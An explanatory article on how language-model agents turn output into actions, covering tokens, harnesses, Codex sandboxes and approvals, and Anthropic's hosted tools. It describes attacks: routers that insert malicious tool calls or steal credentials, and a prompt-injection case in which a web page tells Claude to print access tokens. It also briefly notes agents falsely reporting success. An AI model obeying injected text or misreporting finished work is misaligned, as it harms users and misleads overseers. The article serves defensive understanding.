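# Model inference and the agent loop: which component runs the commands when a language model uses tools

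## What the model produces and what other software does with it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of numerical settings, called weights. Its input is a sequence of text fragments, and its output is a score for every fragment that could come next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use these models to edit files, search the web and run commands on a computer. The model produces text naming a command, and a separate program reads the text and starts the command, although people usually say that the model ran it. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The command may run on a machine that belongs to the user, the AI company or somebody else.

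The damage a model's output can cause depends on which program reads it and what that program has permission to do.

### From text to tokens and back

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer converts text into these numbers. BentoML, a vendor of software for running models, gives an example in its handbook *How does LLM inference work*. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer splits the sentence "BentoML supports custom LLM inference." into nine tokens. The company's name takes up three of them, "B", "ento" and "ML", which have the numbers 33, 13969 and 4123.

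Inference is the running of a trained model on an input, and the software that does it is an inference engine. At each step the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, as Modular's *How does LLM inference work* explains. The engine turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

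$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. According to the inference vendor Baseten, the engine always picks the highest-scoring token when the temperature is 0 or k is 1. The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a stop token or the output reaches a length limit.

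Even at this level, ordinary code performs many of the steps. In vLLM, an open-source inference server, the model computes the next-token scores, while the engine's tasks include choosing which requests to run next and how to batch them, according to fusheng-ji's *The Life of a Request Inside vLLM*. The cloud company Ubicloud writes that vLLM converts between text and tokens outside the core engine that executes the model.

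Suppose the output is `ls`, the Unix command that lists the files in a folder. The engine has picked one or two numbers, and other code has converted them into two letters. The letters are still ordinary text, held in memory or sent over a network, and no command has run. A listing appears only if some program passes the letters to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, on a machine that has a folder to list.

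That step is easy to find in mini-swe-agent, a coding agent from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the SWE-bench coding benchmark. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is the bash shell, and it does not need the tool-calling features that model providers offer. It passes each command from the model's output to `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function that starts another program. To run the commands in an isolated container, a developer replaces `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`. The model does not change, but the same `ls` command now lists a folder inside the container.

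### Three roles

*Inference* produces output tokens from input tokens. The *harness* is the program that builds the model's input, reads its output, determines whether to act on it and sends the result back. It runs the agent loop, the repeated cycle of model output, tool execution and new model input. The *execution environment* is the machine, container or outside service where the action takes place.

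"Harness" is the least settled of these terms. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) traces the word from horse tack to software testing, programs that run models against benchmarks, and agents. Macedo proposes a strict test under which a harness needs a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. A bare script that executes whatever text arrives would fail this test. A looser definition is more useful for identifying what ran a command, because a script with no controls also runs commands and is the kind people should worry about most.

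Writers also disagree about what the harness includes. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts everything except the model, including the filesystem and the sandbox (an execution environment with enforced limits on files, network and processes). Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, include sandboxing but exclude what the agent works on, such as the codebase. It is practical to treat the execution environment as separate from the harness because a harness on a laptop can send commands to a data centre, and any damage from a bad command happens there.

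The three jobs don't have to be done by separate programs or machines. Gertler and colleagues say the same of their more detailed list of eight harness components, which "name functions rather than required software modules". Someone running a small model at home may do all three jobs on one computer. Codex can run commands on the user's computer while inference happens on OpenAI's servers, and some inference servers also run tools. Calling a piece of software a "server", "agent" or "assistant" therefore doesn't specify which job it does.

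### The same output, a different action

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, put the division into symbols. Their agent is a pair, a model $M$ with fixed weights and a harness $H$, and the harness consists of two functions. One, $\phi$, builds the model's input. The other, $\psi$, interprets the model's output. If $\tau$ is the history of the task so far, and leaving aside the stored memory and installed add-ons that both functions can also consult, a single step is

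$$c = \phi(\tau), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid c), \qquad a = \psi(y, \tau)$$

The harness builds a context $c$ from the history, the model samples an output $y$ from $c$, and the harness maps $y$ to an action $a$. Carrying out $a$ produces an observation, which the harness adds to the history, and the cycle starts again. The function $\psi$ covers parsing and validating the output, as well as changing it, blocking it or asking a person to confirm.

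Let $y$ be the string `rm -r reports`, which in a Unix shell deletes the folder "reports" and everything in it. A chat program's $\psi$ prints the string on the screen. A coding agent's $\psi$ may pass it to a shell, which deletes the folder. Another agent's $\psi$ compares the string with a list of forbidden commands and returns an error, and yet another waits for the user to click a button. The weights, the context and the output are the same in all of these cases, and only $\psi$, which is ordinary software, differs.

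The comparison holds for only one step, because different actions lead to different observations. The harness then builds a different context, and the next outputs may have little in common. Gertler and colleagues also point out that developers train models together with particular harnesses, which makes the boundary between model and harness a little less clear. The formula is useful for working out which component produced an effect, but it cannot predict how a whole run would have gone under another harness.

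*ClawGym II* (2026) has a similar formula, in which the harness takes the state of the workspace, the context and the model's action and returns a new workspace, an observation and a new context. But it uses "action" to mean the model's output before the harness processes it. This notation hides the step at which a string becomes an operation, so Ruan's version is better for tracing responsibility.

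Sources disagree about how much judgement belongs in $\psi$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves reasoning entirely to the model and has the harness execute the output without second-guessing it. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, write that "a proposal is not an executed action" and expect the harness to validate proposals and reject or repair them where necessary. The survey is closer to how careful products work. For example, a harness that stops a deletion to ask the user first is second-guessing the model, as the user wants it to.

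### Tool schemas, tool calls and tool results

Early tool-using agents relied on free text. The prompt told the model to write its next action in a set form, and a person or program had to find the action in the text and run it. In *Build an agent from scratch*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, an agent has to find the combined weight of a Border Collie and a Scottish Terrier. The instructor first acts as part of the harness, running each requested action by hand, and then automates this with a loop and a regular expression, a search pattern that finds the action in the model's text. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a structured alternative. The company had fine-tuned models to detect when a function was needed and to output its arguments as JSON, a standard format for structured data. The developer's code still executed the function. In *OpenAI*,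 a blog note published the same day, Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", after an earlier method that interleaves reasoning with actions. OpenAI's announcement also included an early warning that untrusted text in a tool's output can instruct the model to do things nobody intended, a problem people now call prompt injection.

In the structured method, the developer describes each tool in a schema that gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, uses the example of a tool named `get_weather`, which takes a location and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit. OpenAI's service inserts the schema into the system message, the instructions at the head of the model's input, and bills the developer for the extra tokens. The model's access to a tool therefore consists of extra text in its context. Anthropic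 notes that Claude receives the schema and later the result, but never the tool's code.

For a question about the weather in Paris, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The application sends the question and the schema.
2. The model outputs a tool call, structured text with the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris".
3. The application runs its own weather code with that argument.
4. The application sends a second request, with the schema, the question, the tool call and the tool result, for instance a temperature of 25 degrees.
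5. The model outputs a sentence with the temperature in it, or another tool call.

The tool result is whatever the application sends back. In another example from OpenAI's guide, a horoscope function returns the same prediction for every sign, that the reader will befriend a baby otter next Tuesday. The model receives only that string, so how the function produced the text has no effect on the model's answer.

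OpenAI's "strict" setting makes tool calls conform reliably to the schema. Baseten describes how inference software can direct output towards a required format by adjusting the token scores after each pass through the model. This controls only the form of the call, so a valid call can still name the wrong folder.

A tool-call parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's raw tokens, and it can fail. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on the forum of the agent framework LangChain, describes one such failure. A developer had built an agent that searched a user manual, using OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b model on Microsoft's Azure service. The agent handled questions that took a couple of searches, but on questions that needed five or more, it sometimes showed the user a raw, unparsed tool call as its final answer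 and stopped without running the search. The developer found that the model had written these calls in the part of its output meant for reasoning, where the parser did not handle them. A modified wrapper that looked for such calls and converted them got the agent working without any change to the model. Another poster insisted that the model was still at fault because LangChain is only a wrapper. Both have a point, since the model did depart from its format and the surrounding code did treat a tool request as an answer.

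### Who runs the tool

A client-executed tool runs in the application that called the model. A server-executed tool runs on the systems of the company that operates the model service, inside the same request. Anthropic sorts its tools like this:

| Kind of tool | Who writes the schema | Who runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| User-defined, such as a query to a company's database | The developer | The developer's application |
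| Anthropic-schema, such as `bash` and `text_editor` | Anthropic | The developer's application |
| Server-executed, such as `web_search` and `code_execution` | Anthropic | Anthropic's servers |

The commands in the middle row run wherever the developer's application sends them. This is easy to get wrong because Anthropic publishes the `bash` schema and has trained Claude on it, which makes the tool look like an Anthropic product.

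The application runs the loop when tools are client-executed. Each response includes a stop reason, and if the stop reason is `tool_use`, the application runs the requested tools and sends the results in a new request. This repeats until a response has a different stop reason. For server-executed tools, Anthropic's infrastructure runs the loop, and one request can trigger several searches or code runs before the application receives a response.

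The model's output may not show where its commands run. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that runs terminal commands, describes a hosted mode and a local mode. Both use the same two kinds of record, `shell_call` for the requested commands and `shell_call_output` for the results. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in hosted mode, OpenAI's service forwards the commands to a container and includes the output in the model's next context. That container has no outbound network access by default, and commands in it cannot use `sudo` to act as administrator. In local mode, the developer's own program runs the commands with whatever access the developer has given it.

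LLM is the usual abbreviation for a large language model and also the name of a command-line program for using one. When LLM's *Tools* states that "LLM itself" executes the tool, that phrase refers to the program.

### Four questions for any case

When somebody reports that "the AI" ran, deleted or sent something, four questions sort out which component did what.

1. **Where were the tokens generated?** The answer identifies the machine that processed the prompt. It leaves open where any command ran.

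2. **What parsed them?** Some piece of code treated a stretch of text as a request for action. It may belong to the model provider, to an agent framework or to the developer, and a flaw in it can lose a request or act on text that should have remained text.

3. **What carried out the action, and with whose permissions?** A program started with `subprocess.run` ordinarily has the same access to files as the user account that started the harness. Gertler and colleagues separate two kinds of limit here. A sandbox fixes what a process can reach, and a permission policy fixes what the agent may do within that boundary without asking. A process in an intact sandbox can still wipe out the work inside it.

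4. **What record shows that it happened?** The model's own statement that a task is finished is more sampled text, and Macedo describes agents that meet an obstacle and report a success that never took place. A tool call in a log shows only that the model produced a request. Anthropic's service can even return a call to a server-executed tool with no result attached, because the tool will not run until the application has sent back other results. Better evidence comes from the execution environment, such as a command's exit status, a changed file or a network log. OpenAI advises developers to record both the hosts that a session requested and the destinations it actually contacted.

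## A coding agent whose commands run on the user's computer

Codex CLI is the terminal version of OpenAI's Codex. A developer installs it on a laptop, opens a project folder and types a request in plain English. In the standard setup, the model runs on OpenAI's servers and the shell commands run on the laptop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the messages that pass between the servers and the laptop. The harness it describes also underlies OpenAI's other Codex products.

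### One task, message by message

Bolin's example task is to add an architecture diagram to `README.md`, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. Codex first assembles a request for the Responses API, the interface through which programs use OpenAI's models. Shortened, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "instructions": "(general guidance for the model)",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "shell", ...},
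    {"name": "update_plan", ...},
    {"type": "web_search", ...},
    {"name": "mcp__weather__get-forecast", ...}
  ],
  "input": [
    {"role": "developer", "content": "(description of the sandbox)"},
    {"role": "user", "content": "(current folder and shell)"},
    {"role": "user", "content": "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md"}
  ]
}
```

The tools in this list run in different places. `shell` starts a process on the user's computer, and `update_plan` is part of Codex itself. `web_search` is a server-executed tool that comes with the Responses API. The weather tool belongs to an MCP server, a program that provides tools to a harness through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

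OpenAI's server converts the request into a prompt. It puts its own system message first, followed by the tools, the instructions and the input. The server controls only the content of the system message. The program on the laptop supplies the rest, including the two entries under the "user" role, although the user typed only one of them.

The model then produces tokens, and the server returns them as a stream of structured events. One event contains a tool call:

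```json
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_8675309",
 "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"cat README.md\", ...}"}
```

`cat` is the Unix command that prints a file. So far no program has opened the README, and OpenAI's server couldn't open it, because the file is on the laptop. Codex reads the event, starts `cat README.md` in the project folder and collects what the command prints. It then adds two items to the input list, the tool call it received and this tool result:

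```json
{"type": "function_call_output",
 "call_id": "call_8675309",
 "output": "<p align=\"center\">..."}
```

The matching `call_id` links the result to the request. Codex sends the longer list back to the API, and the model produces its next output with the README's text in its context. That output may be another tool call, such as one that edits the file. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user and no more tool calls. In Bolin's example, the message is "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

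| | User's computer | OpenAI's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Codex, the shell, the sandbox | Inference engine, model weights, web search |
| Instructions | Tool descriptions, general guidance, the user's own settings | The system message |
| Project files | The originals | Copies of whatever Codex includes in a request |
| Conversation | The full list of items | The list that arrives with each request |

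### Why every request repeats the conversation

The requests are stateless, so the server can answer each one without a stored record of earlier ones. The Responses API has an option, `previous_response_id`, that lets a client refer to an earlier response, but Codex did not use it when Bolin wrote, partly to support customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data. Some of the model's reasoning still has to carry over between requests, so the server returns it to the user's computer in an encrypted form that the user cannot read, and Codex sends it back each time. For these customers, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but does not retain the data.

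The price of this design is a prompt that grows with every step. If the first request contains $p$ tokens and each round adds $d$ more, then over $n$ requests Codex sends a total of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(p+kd) = np + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

tokens. Suppose that $p$ is 10,000, $d$ is 1,000 and the task takes 100 requests. The last request is 109,000 tokens long, but the total comes to 5.95 million. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data is quadratic in the length of the conversation.

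Prompt caching keeps computation from growing in the same way. When the beginning of a prompt exactly matches an earlier one, the server can reuse its previous work on that part. Codex therefore adds new items at the end and avoids changing old ones. An early version of Codex's MCP support listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to cause cache misses.

A conversation can also outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle at once. Codex deals with this by compaction. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex requests a shorter list of items from the API to replace the old one.

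A server that keeps nothing between requests still receives private data repeatedly, because the agent resends the conversation with each request. If `cat` prints a password, the next request contains it, and so does every later one until compaction removes it.

### Describing a limit and enforcing it

The first input item in Bolin's trace states which folders the model may write to, whether commands have network access, and when the model should ask the user for permission. This text makes the model more likely to request commands that will work, but it can't block any command.

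The operating system enforces the limits on what commands can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt policies on a Mac. On Linux it uses `bwrap` and seccomp, which restrict the files a process can reach and the requests it can make to the system. Windows has its own version of these restrictions. The operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts inherits them, as OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows version, so a script cannot escape the limits by launching another script.

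Without the description of the sandbox, the model would waste time requesting forbidden commands and receiving error messages. The sandbox is still needed because the model might follow the description for months and then request a command that breaks the rules, which would run if nothing blocked it. When a user changes the sandbox settings during a conversation, Codex adds a new message to keep the description accurate.

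Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Codex does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An MCP server could therefore delete files anywhere on the disk even if the user has forbidden shell commands from writing outside the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox also excludes MCP servers, as well as file tools and hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work), according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

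Users can close part of this gap. The `codex sandbox` command runs a program they choose under the same kind of limits, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example with an MCP server. Codex also asks for approval before any MCP tool call labelled destructive. Whoever wrote the server supplies that label, so the protection depends on the label being accurate.

### Sandbox modes and approvals

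Codex users choose the sandbox mode and the approval policy separately. OpenAI documents these combinations:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex reads files. It asks before editing, running commands or using the network. |
| `read-only` | `never` | Codex reads files and can do nothing else. |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder. It asks before writing elsewhere or using the network. |
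| `danger-full-access` | `never` | No sandbox and no questions. |

The third row is the usual default for a folder under version control, where the developer can undo bad edits. For other folders, the recommended mode in Codex is read-only. The shortcut for the last row is `--yolo`, which OpenAI advises against using.

In read-only mode, the `never` policy is the most restrictive choice in the table, because Codex cannot leave the sandbox without approval and never asks for it. The last row is dangerous because it has no sandbox.

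In the default mode, the writable area includes temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The project's `.git` folder, which holds the version history, stays read-only, so a stray command can damage the working files but not the saved history. Web search works even though commands have no network access, because OpenAI's servers do the searching. By default, the results come from an index OpenAI maintains, not live pages, which reduces exposure to prompt injection but doesn't remove it.

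Codex restricts reading much less than writing. OpenAI notes that in the default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer. This weakens the protection that people expect from blocking the network. A sandboxed command cannot send a private key to a stranger's website, but it can print the key. Codex, which needs the network to reach the model, will then include the key in its next request to the model's endpoint (the address that receives Codex's requests). Users can prevent this by making chosen files unreadable, which OpenAI recommends for local secrets.

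Approval has a weakness of its own, which is that people tire of it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that frequent prompts about harmless commands drive users to full access. Their alternative is to have a separate reviewer agent answer the prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) they illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

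- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 needed to leave it, and the reviewer approved 713 of those.
- Of the 7 that the reviewer rejected, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The figures measure how much interruption the reviewer saves, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer also never examines the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where a command could wreck the project's own files.

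These settings change often. In mid-2026, *Agent approvals & security* still listed an `untrusted` policy, under which Codex asks before running any command not known to be safe. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an August blog post, reports that OpenAI has since retired this policy and that it has removed `--full-auto`, a flag that many scripts used to run Codex without prompts. A newer system of permission profiles is in beta, and OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that the profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings. Someone who configures both may be relying on limits that Codex ignores.

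Defaults vary by product. The sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app is off until the user turns it on for a project, according to GitHub (2026). Once it is on, a shell that cannot enforce the requested limits fails with an error instead of running unprotected. Knowing that a coding agent has a sandbox is therefore weak assurance without also knowing whether the sandbox is on and which tools it covers.

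### Moving the model leaves the shell where it was

Codex reads the address of its model service from a configuration file. Any server that implements the Responses API can replace OpenAI's, because each request contains what the server needs to continue. In November 2025, Willison ran Codex on his laptop and connected it over a private network to gpt-oss-120b on a small NVIDIA computer he owned. He used this setup to build a clone of Space Invaders. Inference ran on the NVIDIA computer instead of in a data centre, while the harness still ran on the laptop.

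This separation undermines two common inferences about safety.

An agent whose model runs in the cloud can still act on the user's own machine, as the README trace shows. The trace is typical, since running commands on the user's computer is among the things Codex does most often, as Bolin writes in introducing the sandbox. Codex cloud is a separate product that runs commands in containers on OpenAI's side, with no access to the user's computer. Because the two products share a name and a harness, a user can't tell where commands run just from knowing that they use Codex. A user who gets this wrong may turn on full access, believing that any damage will happen somewhere else.

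Running the model on the user's own hardware makes the agent more private, but does not by itself make it safe. Prompts and file contents stay on that hardware unless another tool sends them out. But the shell has the same permissions as before. If a model produces `rm -r reports` and Codex runs the command without a sandbox, the command deletes the folder wherever the model is running. A malicious instruction in a downloaded file can also reach a local model as easily as a remote one.

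A home setup may need stronger limits, because the models that fit on home hardware are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools for running agents more safely and mentions smaller, less capable models as one of the uses. The tools let Codex, Claude Code or another agent called Pi run all its commands inside a separate Linux system, which can reach only the folders and websites that the user allows. This changes where the commands run, and the model can stay where it is. For someone worried about deleted files, that is more useful than moving the model.

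Containers can serve the same purpose. If a container already provides the isolation a user needs, OpenAI's documentation suggests running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. OpenAI warns against this setting on a bare laptop, but it is acceptable in a container because the container limits what Codex can access. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for projects the user trusts.

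### Trusting whatever sends the tool call

Codex acts on the tool call it receives, which may differ from the one the model produced. Many developers connect their agents to models through an API router, a service that offers models from several companies at one address and manages the access keys. The router forwards each request to a model provider and passes the response back.

Encryption does not protect the user from the router. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router ends the encrypted connection from the user's computer and opens another one to the provider, so it has the prompts, tool calls and tool results as readable text. It could replace `cat README.md` with a different command, and the agent could not detect the change. This is especially serious for a coding agent because its tools run with the developer's own permissions.

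This kind of attack differs from prompt injection, in which the model itself produces the harmful call. A dishonest router can change the model's output after it is generated, without altering the model's context, and safety training has no effect on that step. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Alignment Isn't Enough* that even a perfectly aligned model gives no protection against it.

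Some routers already do this. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key they had exposed to it.

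Nine in 428 is about 2 per cent, enough to show that the threat is real. The figure is not an estimate of the chance that an average developer's router is malicious, because the sample came from the cheap and informal end of the market and did not weight routers by how many people use them.

Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected decoy services and observed the traffic through them, which included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91 per cent), Codex was already running in `--yolo` mode, with no sandbox and no approvals. People whose traffic reaches such services are probably less careful than most, so the 91 per cent shouldn't be read as a figure for all Codex users. Users in that mode matter most to an attacker, though, because an altered command would run on their machines immediately and without limits.

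Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested how four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode) respond when a router inserts a harmful tool call. They recorded the agents working on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the recorded model responses through their own router, which inserted one harmful call into each run. Replaying the responses kept the model's part constant, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the inserted call. They tried each of 400 harmful calls on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

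None of the agents refused an inserted call before execution in any permission mode the researchers tested, including Codex's default preset and full access. In one run, an agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, when the router added an unrelated command that downloaded and ran a script. The command ran without review.

Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to read and plan without changing anything, failed to stop the inserted call. Fu and colleagues found that the restriction existed only in the prompt. The call would run even if the model obeyed the restriction, because the call had not come from the model. The built-in automatic reviewers also failed, because their requests went through the same router that might have tampered with the agent's calls.

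The zero counts only refusals before execution; Fu and colleagues did not measure what a sandbox stopped afterwards. Codex's default preset is designed to run commands inside the sandbox without asking, so zero refusals is the expected result. If a command then tried to download something, the sandbox's network block would normally stop it. The experiment cannot show whether that happened, particularly because the agents ran in containers, where Codex's Linux sandbox sometimes cannot start. The researchers also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, and ran each combination of task and inserted call only once.

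Users are unlikely to notice an attack from the quality of the agent's work. In tests of Claude Code with four models, the inserted calls lowered the task success rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues tried two defences on Claude Code. The first, a list of permitted web domains and software packages, blocked 31 to 44 per cent of the harmful calls, depending on how the router had disguised them. The second, using reviewer models, blocked 39 to 64 per cent once the researchers connected the reviewers directly to their providers so that the router could not interfere. Both defences also blocked legitimate work. With the worst-performing reviewer, about half of the blocked calls were harmless.

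A more direct remedy would be for the model provider to sign each response cryptographically, so that the harness could detect any change. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of Liu's study, reports that the researchers found no major provider that signs its tool calls. None of the four agent frameworks they tested, including Codex, checked whether a response had been altered. Until that changes, a user can avoid the problem by connecting directly to the provider. A user can also limit the damage with a sandbox, because the operating system applies the same limits to a command whether the model or a router wrote it.

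Even with signed tool calls, the user would still have to trust the model to produce safe commands. A valid signature proves that a tool call came from the provider unchanged, but the provider's model can still produce `rm -r reports` by mistake.

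## A hosted service that separates the harness from the sandbox

Codex CLI runs its shell commands on the user's laptop. Anthropic's customers can instead have the company run tools for them. Developers who call Claude through the Messages API, Anthropic's basic interface to its models, can turn on server-executed tools such as web search. Customers can also use Managed Agents, which Anthropic released as a public beta in April 2026. With this service, Anthropic runs the harness, stores the history and, by default, provides the container where the commands run.

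### A web search inside one request

Suppose an application asks Claude about recent progress in quantum computing and includes `web_search` in its list of tools. The model outputs a search request. Anthropic's server runs the search, adds the results to the model's context and runs the model again. The application then receives one response that contains the request, the results and the answer. In Anthropic's *Server tools*, a page of developer documentation, the request looks like this (with the identifier shortened):

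```json
{"type": "server_tool_use",
 "id": "srvtoolu_01A2...",
 "name": "web_search",
 "input": {"query": "latest quantum computing breakthroughs"}}
```

A tool call that the application has to run has the type `tool_use` instead. The search results arrive in a separate block, `web_search_tool_result`, which repeats the search call's identifier so a program can match the results to the call.

The model may search again after reading the results. By default the server stops after 10 iterations, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, and returns the unfinished response with the stop reason `pause_turn`. To continue, the application adds that response to the conversation unchanged and sends everything back with the same tools and no new user message. A continued turn can pause again, so Anthropic advises developers to cap the number of continuations. The application therefore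 decides whether the loop continues past the limit, even though the server runs it. An application that treats `pause_turn` as a normal ending will show its user an unfinished answer.

An application can also lose work when it uses the code execution tool, which runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The response includes the container's ID. If the application leaves this ID out of the next request, the code runs in a new container without the earlier files, although the conversation still mentions them.

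A tool may also run code that its name doesn't suggest. By default, newer versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools filter results by running code on Anthropic's servers. Unless the developer turns this filtering off, these versions are ineligible for zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep the customer's data.

### A server tool that waits for the customer

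Claude can request a server-executed tool and a client-executed tool at the same time. In Anthropic's example, a user wants a summary of a web article and also wants to know what system the computer is running. The model requests `web_fetch`, which runs on Anthropic's servers, and `run_command`, a tool that the developer has defined, with the argument `uname -a`. This Unix command prints details of the operating system. The exchange then goes as follows:

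1. Anthropic's server runs neither tool. It returns both requests with the stop reason `tool_use`.
2. The application runs `uname -a` and sends back the output, a line identifying a Linux machine.
3. The server adds this output to the unfinished turn, fetches the article and runs the model again.
4. The next response starts with the article's text, followed by Claude's answer about both.

After the first step, the only sign that the fetch has not happened is the missing result block. If the application crashes before it replies, Anthropic's server never fetches the article. Someone who counted pages visited by counting `server_tool_use` blocks would then get a number that is too high. They would need to count the matching result blocks instead, which can be in a later response.

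### From one container to three parts

With server-executed tools, the application still stores the conversation and sends every request. Managed Agents takes over both jobs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the customer defines an agent (a model, its instructions and its tools) and an environment for it to run in. The customer then starts a session and sends it messages, and Anthropic runs the loop for minutes or hours.

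Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from 8 April 2026, describes an earlier design that kept the harness and the session's history in the same container where the commands ran. This was simple to build, because the harness could edit files directly and the engineers had no interfaces between services to design. But when a container failed, its session was lost. When a session got stuck, the engineers could see only its stream of events, in which a bug in the harness looked the same as a dropped network packet or a dead container. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held customers' data.

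The harness was also designed on the assumption that the files it worked on were in its own container. Customers who wanted Claude to use systems on their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The current design separates the *session*, a log to which the harness can only add entries, from the *harness* and the *sandbox*. A few calls connect them:

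| Call | Effect |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends a tool's name and input to a sandbox or another tool, and returns a string |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new container from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the session log |

The harness can call `execute` regardless of what handles the call. Anthropic writes that the handler could be a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

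Anthropic describes the change as separating the "brain" from the "hands". The hands are the sandboxes and other tools. In the April post, the brain is both Claude and its harness, which groups the model with the harness although they do different jobs. But Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) uses "brain" for the harness alone.

The harness makes the `execute` call, although the metaphor can suggest that the model operates the sandbox directly. A bug in the harness could therefore send a command to the wrong sandbox and cause damage even if the model's output was correct.

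### Two crashes

Suppose Claude is fixing a bug and asks to run the project's tests. The harness calls `execute`, and the container dies halfway through. The harness treats this as a failed tool call and passes the error to Claude. If Claude asks to run the tests again, `provision` can set up a new container and the work continues.

The log survives this crash, but it records the history of the work and doesn't contain a copy of the disk. Edits that existed only in the crashed container may be lost, and Claude may have to redo them. Anthropic saves a container's state when a session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). This helps more with a planned pause than with a failure in the middle of a task.

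If the harness crashes but the container is fine, the service starts a new harness with `wake`. The new harness retrieves the log with `getSession` and resumes from the last event. The crashed harness held nothing that needed to survive, because it wrote events to the log as it worked and any harness can build the model's next input from that log.

A harness could fail after a command has run but before the result reaches the log. The new harness might then find a request with no result and be unable to determine whether the command ran. It can safely repeat a test but not a payment. For actions like payments, the records of the service that received the request are better evidence of what happened than the session log.

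The log also lets the harness shorten a conversation to fit the context window without destroying the original, since the harness can retrieve earlier events when needed. However, Anthropic stores the transcript until the customer deletes it, so the hosted service is not eligible for zero data retention. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an outside test of the beta, warns that deleting a session erases its history, so companies that rely on the log to investigate incidents should restrict who can delete sessions.

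Separating the parts also let the model start responding sooner. In the old design, every session had to wait for a container before the model could start, even if it never ran a command. In the new one, the model starts at once, and the service provides a container only if the session needs it. Anthropic reports that the median time to first token, the wait before the model begins to respond, fell by about 60 per cent. The 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest twentieth of sessions exceed, fell by over 90 per cent. These figures don't measure security, or how long whole tasks take, since a session that runs commands still needs a container.

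### Keeping credentials away from model-written code

The security argument concerns access tokens, which work like passwords for programs and are unrelated to the tokens that models process. In the single container, code written by Claude ran alongside the session's access tokens. An attacker could hide an instruction in a web page telling Claude to print the environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to programs and that often include keys. If Claude followed the instruction, the command would reveal the tokens. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

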